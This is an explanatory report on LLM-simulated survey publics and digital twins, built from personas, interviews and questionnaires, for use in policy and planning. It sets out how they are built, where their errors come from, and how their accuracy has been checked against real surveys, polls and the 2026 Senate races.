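# AI-simulated publics in policy and planning: bias, community input and checks against real people

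## How a synthetic population is built and what it would have to get right

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that generates text in reply to a prompt. A researcher can tell one to answer as a 34-year-old renter with two children and no car, then ask whether the high street should have a bus lane, and it will produce an opinion. Researchers call the description a persona and a model answering in that role a synthetic respondent. A synthetic population is a group of a few hundred or a few thousand synthetic respondents whose ages, incomes and other characteristics match the make-up of a real town or country. It is also called a "silicon sample" or "synthetic public".

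Governments, planners, campaigners and companies now question synthetic populations, sometimes before asking real people and sometimes instead. How much they can rely on the answers depends a good deal on what they want to know. A simulation can get a town's overall verdict exactly right while getting nearly everything else about the town wrong.

### Why public bodies are tempted

The obvious reasons to simulate a public are money and time. A real survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), while a model can produce something that looks like survey results in minutes for the price of a few requests.

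Real surveys are also getting harder to run. The response rate for the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the US unemployment rate, fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% by February 2020, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). In November 2025, just after a federal government shutdown, it was 64%, which Brookings describes as the lowest in recent history. The sample is still 60,000 eligible households, as it was in 1981, although the population has grown by 61%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. State and local figures are becoming less reliable along with the national ones. *Stakeholders Said Jobs Report Generally Meets Their Needs* (2026), a review by the congressional watchdog GAO, lists falling response rates among the risks to data quality.

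A council that wants to know what renters in one district think of a bus lane has far fewer resources than that federal survey, with its federal budget, so a tool that offers an answer by the afternoon looks attractive.

### Households without opinions

Transport planners used synthetic populations well before they had language models, but by the phrase they mean artificial households built statistically to match census totals. This practice, called population synthesis, does not involve asking the households for their opinions.

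The classic method is iterative proportional fitting. It starts with a survey sample that has a full record for each household, and adjusts the weight of each record until the totals match the census. For example, a sample of 100 households might have 40 owners with a car, 10 owners without one, 20 renters with a car and 30 renters without, while the census shows that 80% of the town's households own their home and 75% have a car. Multiplying the owners' weights by 1.6 and the renters' by 0.4 gives the right share of homeowners, but only 72% of households then have a car. Adjusting the weights again to bring that share up to 75% raises the share of homeowners to 81%. Repeating the two adjustments a few more times brings both shares into line with the census. The builder then draws households at random according to their weights. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner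 Areas* (2025) uses this method to build populations for small municipalities, for example with 500 elderly residents each.

*The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (Darsel, Côme and colleagues, 2026) uses eight attributes, a typical number for transport simulation: age, sex, last diploma, household size, type of work, whether the person is married, the French department they live in and the number of cars. None of these is a preference, though the number of cars comes closest. Such populations are still useful. *Evaluation of Remotely Sensed Inundation Data Sets* used one, with households placed on actual residential buildings, to estimate flood-related emergency visits after Hurricane Harvey.

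A language model can help build a synthetic population without simulating anyone's opinions. In *A large language model framework for sample-free population synthesis*, Jones, Dawson and Mills (2026) had a model invent households for 109 countries from published totals alone, and the output was ages, sexes and family structures. One of their findings also matters for simulated opinion. When they gave the model only the target percentages, the fit was poor. It became good only when every new prompt also included the running totals, so that the model could make up the shortfall.

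That kind of feedback is available because a census exists. Builders can check artificial households against published totals, and those who built the Hurricane Harvey population also checked it against variables they had left out of the fitting. No census covers attitudes such as opinions about bus lanes, so when a simulation produces them, somebody has to ask real people before anyone can know how good it is.

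### From a persona to a percentage

Simulating opinion starts with a list of profiles. The builder can copy these from real survey records, as in the first silicon samples, or draw them from demographic totals. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) drew 5,441 profiles from totals, matching the number of real respondents in the 2020 American National Election Studies survey it imitated. Drawing from totals requires less detailed data, but drawing each attribute separately may produce implausible combinations, such as a widowed 19-year-old with a doctorate.

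The next step is to put the profile into words as a persona, which can be a bulleted list of demographics or a short self-description. One persona used in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) opens with "I am a 68-year-old male from Australia" and goes on to describe a traditional, fairly trusting Roman Catholic who is moderately active in the community. Those extra traits came from the real respondent's survey answers. Digital twins go furthest in drawing on a real person's answers, with each persona built from one person's interview or long questionnaire.

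The builder then combines the persona with a question. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) uses a prompt with four parts: an instruction, the persona, a few answers the same respondent has already given, and the new question with its options. Most earlier studies asked every question separately, so nothing connected a synthetic respondent's view on buses with their view on taxes.

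Researchers can also skip the simulated respondents and ask the model what percentage of a group, such as Republicans, would pick each option. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) call this estimation, and they call having the model play one person at a time emulation. On 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey, chat models were generally better at estimation, while "base" models, which are trained only to predict text, were better at emulation. This may explain some of the conflicting results in the field, since most people would choose a chat model to play personas.

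The builder then repeats the request for every persona and turns the replies into countable answers. Some replies will be unusable. When Chen and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for a probability for each option on an international values survey, 85% of its replies were invalid. Dropping that many replies without reporting it would leave out most of the sample.

The last step is weighting, which gives each group its real share of the population:

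*simulated topline = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × simulated support in that group)*

The topline is the overall percentage giving each answer. Weighting corrects for a sample with too many homeowners and too few renters. If the renters' simulated answers are wrong, weighting leaves them wrong and counts them in the topline at renters' census share.

### Where the errors get in

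The training text is the earliest source of error. People who write a lot online are not a random sample of the public, and their writing covers many years. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text from as late as 2024 and 2025 with a 2019 survey, and note that it is unclear whether a model simulates the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

Companies then train the raw model further, on example answers and human ratings, to make it a helpful assistant, and this changes simulated opinion a lot. Ziaei measured the spread (standard deviation) of simulated answers from one model, Llama 3.1 70B, at different stages of this training. The raw model's spread was 1.22 times that of real people. After the first stage of further training it was 0.59 times, and accuracy had risen by less than one percentage point. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark comparing 13 raw models with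 their later-trained versions, found that the extra training improved simulation on questions where people mostly agree but worsened it on those where opinion is most divided, the kind of question consultations tend to be about.

Synthetic respondents also tend to give socially approved answers, as people do in surveys. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) looks for ways to reduce this bias in synthetic surveys.

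Personas introduce their own errors, and adding detail can make them worse. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used model-written personas to simulate a US presidential election. The more persona detail the models wrote, the further left the simulated electorate moved, until every state voted Democratic. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) found too many simulated Democratic votes in all nine states it tested.

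The wording of a prompt can also change the answers. Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options and changed nothing else. About 10% of two Claude models' answers to US questions flipped, compared with 1% to 3% when the researchers ran the same prompt twice.

A builder has to make many choices, and Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much they matter. Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the amount of demographic detail and whether the questions were asked together or one at a time. Set-ups that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Cummins then reran a well-known published simulation in 66 alternative versions. The correlation between the simulated pattern of associations and the human one ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A builder who tries a few dozen versions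 and reports the best one has shown very little unless that version also does well on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### Four things to get right

"Accurate" can mean at least four things for a synthetic population. Each has a simple measure.

| What is compared | Formula | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | Mean absolute error: the average, over answer options, of \|simulated % − real %\| | 0 |
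| Subgroups | Subgroup error: the same average, worked out inside one group, such as renters | 0 |
| Individual agreement | Synthetic answers that match the real person's answer ÷ all matched pairs | 100% |
| Spread of opinion | Variance ratio: variance of simulated answers ÷ variance of real answers | 1 |

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 80% own their homes and 20% rent. The council proposes a bus lane. 40% of owners (3,200 people) and 80% of renters (1,600 people) want it, so actual support is 4,800 out of 10,000, or 48%. A simulation puts support at 50% among owners (4,000 people) and 40% among renters (800 people), which also adds up to 4,800 people, or 48%.

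The simulation matches overall support exactly, but it gets the difference between renters and owners wrong. Support for the lane is 40 points higher among real renters than real owners, but 10 points lower among simulated renters than simulated owners. A councillor reading the simulation would conclude that renters need the most persuading, when they are the lane's strongest supporters.

The errors cancel because the signed topline error is the weighted sum of the subgroup errors: 0.8 × (+10) + 0.2 × (−40) = 0. Since there are a quarter as many renters as owners, the simulation's error for renters can be four times as large, in the opposite direction, and the topline error will still be zero. The smaller the group, the larger the error that can be hidden this way, and small groups are often the ones a plan affects most.

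da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, construct a similar case with three groups and three imaginary models. All three models reproduce the pooled answers perfectly. One of them erases the differences between groups, another exaggerates them, and the remaining one has the right amount of difference but gives it to the wrong groups. They then scored real models on four questions from the World Values Survey, in 164 combinations of model version, question and way of asking. Median accuracy on the groups' answers was 0.83 out of 1. That sounds respectable, except that a baseline which ignored demographics and gave every group the same average answer did at least as well in 157 of the 164 cases. On whether the right groups resembled or differed from each other, the median score was 0.06.

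Real models often make the bus-lane kind of mistake. Chen and colleagues found that answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the wrong group highest on an attitude in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The models also produced divisions that barely exist among real people. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models did not fix these problems, and Sonnet exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

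### Matching people and matching the spread

The bus-lane percentages are almost no guide to individual agreement. Suppose each synthetic resident is paired with a real one. Between 12% and 84% of the pairs could give the same answer, depending on which synthetic owners and renters say yes. If the yeses fall at random within each group, 49% of the pairs would match.

Judging that number requires a comparison, and a very crude rule is enough. The rule assigns every resident the majority answer of their group, so all owners say no and all renters say yes. Without a language model, it matches 64% of residents and puts support for the lane at 20%.

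| | Owners in favour | Renters in favour | Topline | Individual agreement | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 40% | 80% | 48% | | |
| Simulation | 50% | 40% | 48% | 49% (random within groups) | 1.00 |
| Majority rule | 0% | 100% | 20% | 64% | 0.64 |

So the method that is better at guessing individual answers is much worse at estimating the total, because it removes all disagreement inside each group. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) also notes that matching the distribution of answers more closely can lower accuracy on single responses. The same trade-off appears in real data. In Ziaei's test on twelve countries, the most accurate model got 57.9% of individual answers right. Giving everyone in a country that country's most common answer would have got 63.2%, but with no spread within the country. That baseline was calculated from the same answers it was scored on. Chen and colleagues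 instead used separate respondents to build a table of what people with the same demographics usually say. None of their four models beat it, and on the international questions every model fell at least 11 points short. An individual accuracy figure is close to meaningless without a baseline like this.

On a yes/no question, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share saying yes. If the simulation gets the town's overall share right, the variance ratio for the whole town must be exactly 1, and the error appears only within groups. Among renters, the simulated variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the real variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The ratio is 1.5, so the simulated renters are more divided than the real ones.

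Usually, though, simulated people differ from one another less than real people do, which is called variance compression. Ziaei reports it as a ratio of standard deviations, which makes it look milder than a ratio of variances would. The most accurate model scored 0.50, meaning half the spread but a quarter of the variance. For Nigeria it scored 0.11, or about 1% of the variance, so the simulated Nigerians gave nearly identical answers.

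Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, offer the best account of why these failures go together. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared answers on 15 attitude questions. The variation explained by the persona's attributes equalled 0.62 of the total variation in human answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 with GPT-5-mini. Among the real people, the same attributes explained only 0.19. The synthetic answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers were, and they correlated only weakly (0.28 and 0.26) with those of the particular person behind each persona. Running the same prompt again did not restore the missing individual differences. A model that works like this can estimate averages tolerably well, since averages are made of typical answers, but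 it will be a poor guide to how much people with similar profiles disagree.

A simulation could pass all four checks and still contain people unlike any real person, because none of the checks covers combinations of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measured how far every real American was from the nearest synthetic one. In their main tests, all six models did worse than a baseline that drew each answer separately from the real percentages for that question. Giving the models a respondent's full answer history, or using stronger models, closed some of the gap. For the bus lane, this would matter if the council also asked, for example, whether residents would accept higher parking charges to pay for it. Even if the percentages for each question were right, the council would not know how many people would accept both.

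## American opinion surveys answered by language models

The United States is the easiest country in which to check a synthetic population. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, publishes individual answers from presidential election years, and pollsters constantly ask about the president, so researchers can nearly always compare a simulated figure with a real one. Having so much published data also makes many tests too easy, because the model's training text may have included the real figure or many similar ones. Researchers have gradually made the tests harder. In 2023 they were simulating past elections, by 2025 they were adding questions too recent to appear in the training text, and in autumn 2026 a polling company simulated elections that had not yet taken place.

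### Backstories from an election survey

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with *Out of One, Many*. They turned the answers of respondents to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 ANES surveys into first-person "backstories", each a few sentences long, with details such as race, age, party, ideology and interest in politics. Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for. The researchers then recorded how likely GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was to complete it with each candidate's name. Simulated and reported votes had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94, depending on the year.

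From this they argued that a language model contains many patterns of opinion rather than a single average one, and that a backstory selects the pattern typical of people of that kind. They named this property "algorithmic fidelity" and gave four conditions for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from a person's, and the text should fit the backstory and follow naturally from it. The fourth and most demanding condition is that attitudes, behaviour and demographics should be related to one another in the simulated data as they are in the real data.

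Vote choice is an easy test of that last condition. A backstory containing the words "strong Republican" mostly reveals the vote, and a rule predicting that every partisan votes for their own party's candidate would also do very well. GPT-3 did badly on independents, whose backstories contain no such clue. Memorized results are less of a concern for 2020, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But party loyalty hardly changes from one election to the next, so a model could get 2020 mostly right without any information about that year.

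### Whose opinions come out

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) first gave a set of models about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, without assigning them personas, and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. Models that companies had trained further on human ratings leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and better-off people, and one of them gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model which group to answer for improved the match only modestly.

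So a persona has to shift the model's answers away from a default that is not the average citizen's. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some participants spoke for their own group, and others guessed what members of a group they did not belong to would say. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' guesses than to what members said about themselves.

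They attribute this to people seldom stating their identity when they write online. Sighted people often write the texts that contain the words "blind person", and a prompt using those words draws on such texts. The models' answers also varied less within each group than people's did, which is the "flattening" in the title. Replacing the label with a name common in the group reduced the misportrayal without removing it. A council would most like to simulate the groups it finds hardest to reach, but for those groups the model may be returning other people's idea of what they think.

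*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, using ANES questions, found that synthetic respondents choose the socially acceptable answer to sensitive questions more often than real respondents do. The human answers already contain some of this bias, and the models add to it. Rewriting the questions in neutral, third-person wording brought the simulated answers closer to the real ones. Instructing the models to answer sincerely or think analytically did not consistently help and tended to make the answers more uniform.

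### Good averages and wrong relationships

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested algorithmic fidelity by giving ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas copied from real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. They asked how warmly each persona felt, from 0 to 100, towards social and political groups. The average scores were close to the real ones, but individual scores varied much less than those of the real respondents.

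They then estimated regression coefficients from the simulated data, as a political scientist would. A coefficient is the change in the answer associated with one characteristic, such as party, when the others stay the same. In the synthetic data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign, so a characteristic associated with warmer feelings among real people could be associated with cooler feelings among simulated ones. The same prompt also gave different results over a three-month period. *AI-generated survey data*, an online guide for researchers, cites these figures in advising against using synthetic data as a substitute for a survey.

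A public body often needs to know about relationships of this kind, which an accurate average doesn't show. For example, it may already have a fair idea that the town is split on a bus lane, and want to know whether opposition is more common among car owners, people over 65 or people living on the route.

### Pew's test of digital twins

Pew Research Center, a nonprofit whose surveys many of these studies use as a benchmark, published a test of models newer than GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5, with fuller personas, on September 30, 2026. In *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*, Smith and colleagues (2026) created digital twins by prompting models with profile information about respondents, then checked whether the twins' answers could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly overall and were especially prone to error for certain groups, including Republicans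 and Black adults. The choice of AI model also affected the results.

Their chapter on replication, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

A tendency to give each group's majority answer would be enough both to exaggerate the differences between groups and to hide the minority within each. In the bus-lane example, the majority rule made owners and renters each unanimous, which widened the gap between them from 40 points to 100. Real models are less extreme, but a milder tendency would still have both effects, and could make a mild disagreement look severe. A campaigner reading such a result would dismiss people who could be persuaded.

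Two days before Pew's results appeared, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that real people answer the Center's surveys and that it does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew is not neutral on this question, because it has spent decades interviewing people. But its findings agree with those of academics who had no surveys to protect, including Chen and colleagues, who also found that Claude models exaggerated group differences.

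### Verasight's first tests

The most detailed numbers come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people from its own online panel and would lose business if synthetic respondents worked. But it has published its prompts, question wordings and error on each question, so others can check its calculations.

In the first report, *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) based personas on 1,500 adults whom Verasight had surveyed in June 2025. A typical persona was a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree, a moderate who votes as an independent. Morris prompted the models to choose the answer each person was most likely to give. The average topline error ranged from 4 to 23 points across several OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5.

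With GPT-4o-mini, 39% of synthetic respondents approved of Donald Trump, compared with 42% of real ones, which is close enough for many purposes. But the simulation overestimated disapproval among Black respondents, at 85% compared with 70% of the real ones, and underestimated it in the "other race" category, at 40% compared with 60%. About a fifth of the real people who disapproved of Trump had a synthetic counterpart who approved. For the smallest groups, the error could reach 30 points, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*.

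Morris also asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. This planning question was too new at the time to be in the model's training text.

| | Real adults | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The average error is about 21 points, and the simulation puts the wrong side ahead. Its figure for keeping the rules is nearly perfect, so the result looks as if everyone who was unsure had been counted as wanting to limit them. The simulation is still wrong when the undecided are left out. Among real people with an opinion, 39% wanted to limit the rules, 20 points below the simulated figure.

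The prompt partly explains the missing "don't know" answers. Few personas have "don't know" as their most likely answer, so a prompt that asks for the most likely answer will almost never produce it, even where nearly a third of people would choose it. For a planner, this may be the most damaging error in the table. If 29% of residents are undecided, the sensible next step is to explain the proposal to them, but a simulation in which everyone has an opinion would not show that need.

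Adding information did not reliably improve accuracy. When Morris put 50 real people's personas and answers into the prompt as examples, the average error rose from 4 points to 6. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* also found that extra information about respondents can make the answers less accurate. For that report, the company added voting records, each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs, a newer model and an instruction to reason step by step. The fullest version improved the forecast of voting in congressional elections but made the estimate of Trump's approval less accurate.

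### A stronger attempt

Verasight built the best simulation it could, because critics of tests like these can always say that the testers built a poor one. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe the simulation, which they named THESEUS.

The first half of THESEUS is a form of population synthesis. It draws 1,000 adult citizens from the anonymous records of the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and adds facts about each person's area, such as its median income and 2020 vote. The records contain no political information, so statistical models predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. Verasight fitted those models to about 15,000 interviews with real people.

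In the second half, GPT-5.4 receives each profile as a completed interview. One example is a Black man in South Carolina, aged 45 to 64, with a high school diploma or less and an income under $25,000. He is a very liberal independent who did not vote in 2024 and watches network or local television news. The model reasons about the profile and then gives a probability for every answer to 16 questions. Asking for probabilities allows "don't know" to appear, and the prompt includes suggested rates for it, such as 2–5% on presidential approval and 18–35% on unfamiliar policy questions.

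This approach is much more expensive than it sounds. Morris and colleagues put the cost of the 15,000 interviews on Verasight's panel at $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4.50 each. At that rate, a new survey of 1,000 real people would cost about $4,500. THESEUS would have to replace around 15 such surveys to recover the cost of its human data, which would be ageing in the meantime.

Across the 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points. Raising the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 only changed it from 6.8 to 6.7. In a real poll, by contrast, increasing a random sample from 1,000 to 4,000 people cuts the standard error from about 1.6 points to 0.8 when opinion is evenly split. A larger sample reduces random error, but if a model makes the same mistake about every renter, simulating more renters doesn't correct it. A vendor's claim to have polled 100,000 synthetic people is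 therefore little evidence that the poll is accurate.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the error more than any other change, from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude barely changed it, which suggests that the two families of models share many of their biases. Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the final error to the predicted politics of the synthetic people and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. That split is rough at best, because the 3.6 is an average error on different questions, such as party and ideology, and those errors could cancel out or grow when the model predicts opinions on an issue such as tariffs.

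The errors within parties were larger than the topline errors, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough and simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough, which put both groups too close to an even split, but much of this error cancelled out in the national total.

That is the reverse of the exaggerated differences Pew found. The way THESEUS collects answers may account for some of it, since a model that reports probabilities can spread them across several answers instead of picking the stereotypical one, as models tend to do when they must choose. How the synthetic people are built probably matters too. THESEUS uses demographics to predict party, ideology and past vote separately, which would produce too many Democrats with conservative views and too many Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris. Users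 cannot apply a standard correction, such as shrinking every group difference by a third, because the direction of the error depends on the simulation's design.

### Familiar questions and new ones

People who sell or favour synthetic polling reply that its results are often close to real ones. StatSocial advertises an average error of 3.3 points across more than 40 studies in its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*. For the 2024 presidential election, its digital twins gave Trump 49.2% (actual 49.9%) and Harris 49.1% (actual 48.4%). An academic study led from the London School of Economics and New York University compared one synthetic platform with seven online sampling services, using answers from 7,755 people in the UK. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that the synthetic results closely matched the human ones.

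THESEUS did about as well as a second real poll of 1,000 people would have done on two questions: Trump's approval and which party people would vote for in Congress. It did worse on the other 14 questions.

Average error understates how much the questions differ, because it divides the mistakes by the number of possible answers and some questions offer more answers than others. A more telling figure is the share of synthetic respondents who would have to change their answer to match the real percentages. Every point too many on one answer means a point too few on another, so:

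*share in the wrong place = number of answers × average error ÷ 2*

| Question | Possible answers | Average error (points) | Share in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Trump's approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Is the Iran operation a good use of taxpayers' money? | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
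| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Tax cuts, spending or the deficit | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Would consider a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The first two rows show the kind of results a vendor would advertise. In the last row, nearly a third of the simulated respondents are in the wrong answer category. The strike happened after GPT-5.4 was trained, so the survey question about it is a fair example of a new one.

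Novelty doesn't fully explain the errors. Americans have argued about statehood for Washington and about deportation for years, yet THESEUS was less accurate on both than on the Iran operation. Morris and colleagues think the method works when party loyalty nearly determines the answer, as with Trump's approval and congressional voting, where party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation. They think it struggles when people have to weigh trade-offs or haven't thought much about the issue. The prompt warned the model that many people have no view on statehood, budget trade-offs or deportation policy, but those three topics were still among the five with the largest errors.

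Questions about local decisions are much more like those at the bottom of the table than those at the top. A proposed bus lane, for example, isn't tied to a party, is rarely polled, and usually involves a trade-off. In another study, Verasight simulated 2,000 people's answers to 52 questions, most of them outside politics, on subjects such as health care, education and technology. The average error was 14.5 points. That figure excludes questions that allowed several answers, which the researchers dropped from the main analysis because the simulation did so badly on them.

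A more ambitious defence, published by Harvard's Ash Center, is that an AI agent can search for current news before it answers, in case the model's training text is out of date. The operator can also give each synthetic person the news that someone of their background would see. In principle, this allows the agent to handle new questions.

Verasight added the same briefing on current news to every synthetic respondent's prompt, and the answers to most questions got worse. The respondents answered as if the briefing were an instruction about what to say, and their answers became more alike. Giving each respondent the news that such a person would follow might work better, but the builder would need to know what a 45-year-old renter in one district reads and how far they believe it, which is about as hard to find out as their opinion of the bus lane.

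A national estimate did help on recent events. The researchers asked the model to research a topic and guess what percentage of the public would choose each answer, then adjusted the synthetic respondents' probabilities until their total was halfway to that guess. This is the "estimation" that Grief-Albert and colleagues compare with having the model play one person at a time. It may well give a better result, but the thousand synthetic people contribute less to the total than their number suggests, because the total also depends on the national guess.

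### Fourteen Senate races

In all the comparisons so far, the real answers already existed when the researchers ran the simulation, so even a careful team can adjust its prompts until the results match. Researchers can avoid this problem by forecasting an election before the vote.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports forecasts for 14 competitive races, which the company froze five weeks before the November vote. Verasight extended THESEUS-style simulation to individual states, with 1,000 personas in each. It drew the personas from a table of 21 million combinations of characteristics, which it had adjusted to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated each persona's probability of voting for each side.

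| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average tilt towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The root-mean-square error is an average that counts large misses more heavily. Here it measures error in the margin between the two parties, and a miss of 8.3 points on the margin is a miss of roughly 4 points on each party's share. So these figures are not directly comparable with THESEUS's 6.6 points.

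The polls did not have a good year either. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that they got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The synthetic forecasts made the same mistake on a larger scale. How much of the gap between the two methods comes from that tilt can be worked out from Verasight's figures, because the squared error has two parts:

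*(root-mean-square error)² = (average tilt)² + (spread of the errors around that tilt)²*

Removing the tilt leaves a spread of about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and about 5.1 for the polls (√(6.4² − 3.8²)), which shrinks the polls' lead from 1.9 points to about 0.9. The simulation was not much worse than the polls at telling one state from another, but it was noticeably worse at estimating how far the whole country had moved since 2024, possibly because its personas were built to fit the 2024 result.

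The test covered only fourteen races and used preliminary returns, so one extra correct winner means almost nothing. Polls taken five weeks before the election also miss any later changes, as did the simulation. Still, this is the cleanest comparison in the series, and a contested Senate race should suit the method well because party loyalty decides most votes.

Verasight also compared the synthetic voters with group results from the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation mostly got the direction of each group's lean right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated the differences between groups. The largest errors were among young voters, people who had not voted in 2024 and independents, the same groups whose votes GPT-3 could not predict in 2023.

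## Digital twins built from interviews and long questionnaires

A typical persona contains perhaps a dozen facts about someone, and the model fills in the rest from what is usual for people of that age, party and income. If this causes the bias, giving the model far more information about each person should remove it. The poor results of Pew's twins suggest otherwise, but researchers have tested the idea with much richer records, using two-hour interviews at Stanford and a 500-question survey at Columbia. Real information about a person helps, but how much depends on whether it is relevant to the question.

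### What the 85% measures

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, covering people's life stories and views on issues such as policing. To make each person's twin, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told GPT-4o to answer as that person.

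The twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey that covers public policy, race relations, religion and much else. The real participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The twins matched people's first answers 68.85% of the time, and people matched their own first answers 81.25% of the time. The often-quoted 85% is one figure divided by the other:

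*normalized accuracy = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% = 0.85*

The twins got about 69% of the answers right. The score of 0.85 is that accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This adjustment is reasonable, since a twin can't be expected to predict an answer that the person would later change. But it can make twins look more accurate than they are on questions that people answer inconsistently. If people repeat their answer only 60% of the time, a twin that is right 51% of the time also scores 0.85. Readers who learned about the method from Stanford HAI's brief for policymakers, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, need both the raw accuracy and the adjusted score.

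| What the model had | Answers matching the person | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 27% | 0.33 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | about 57% | 0.70 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | about 58% | 0.71 |
| The two-hour interview | 69% | 0.85 |
| The person, two weeks later | 81% | 1 |

Using the interview instead of four basic facts raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, or roughly 20 more correct answers out of 177. That closes nearly half the gap between the demographic persona's accuracy and the person's own consistency. The improvement is on the kind of question a public body might ask.

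### Nineteen studies with new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes the data behind Columbia's twins. Over four rounds, 2,058 people in the US spent an average of 2.42 hours answering 500 questions, which included personality and reasoning tests, economic preferences and a pricing study. In a first test, the twins were 72% accurate on questions held back from them. That is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which looks even better than the Stanford result.

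*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then ran 19 new studies with the same people. It registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Many of the questions were new, so a model could not have learned their results in training.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of six and scores 0.83. Even random guesses score high on this measure, because they are often fairly close.

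| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation between twin and person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full twins beat random guessing by 0.119, and a model given no information about the person beat it by 0.105. Adding demographics increased the margin by 0.012. Adding the other 486 answers increased it by another 0.002, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

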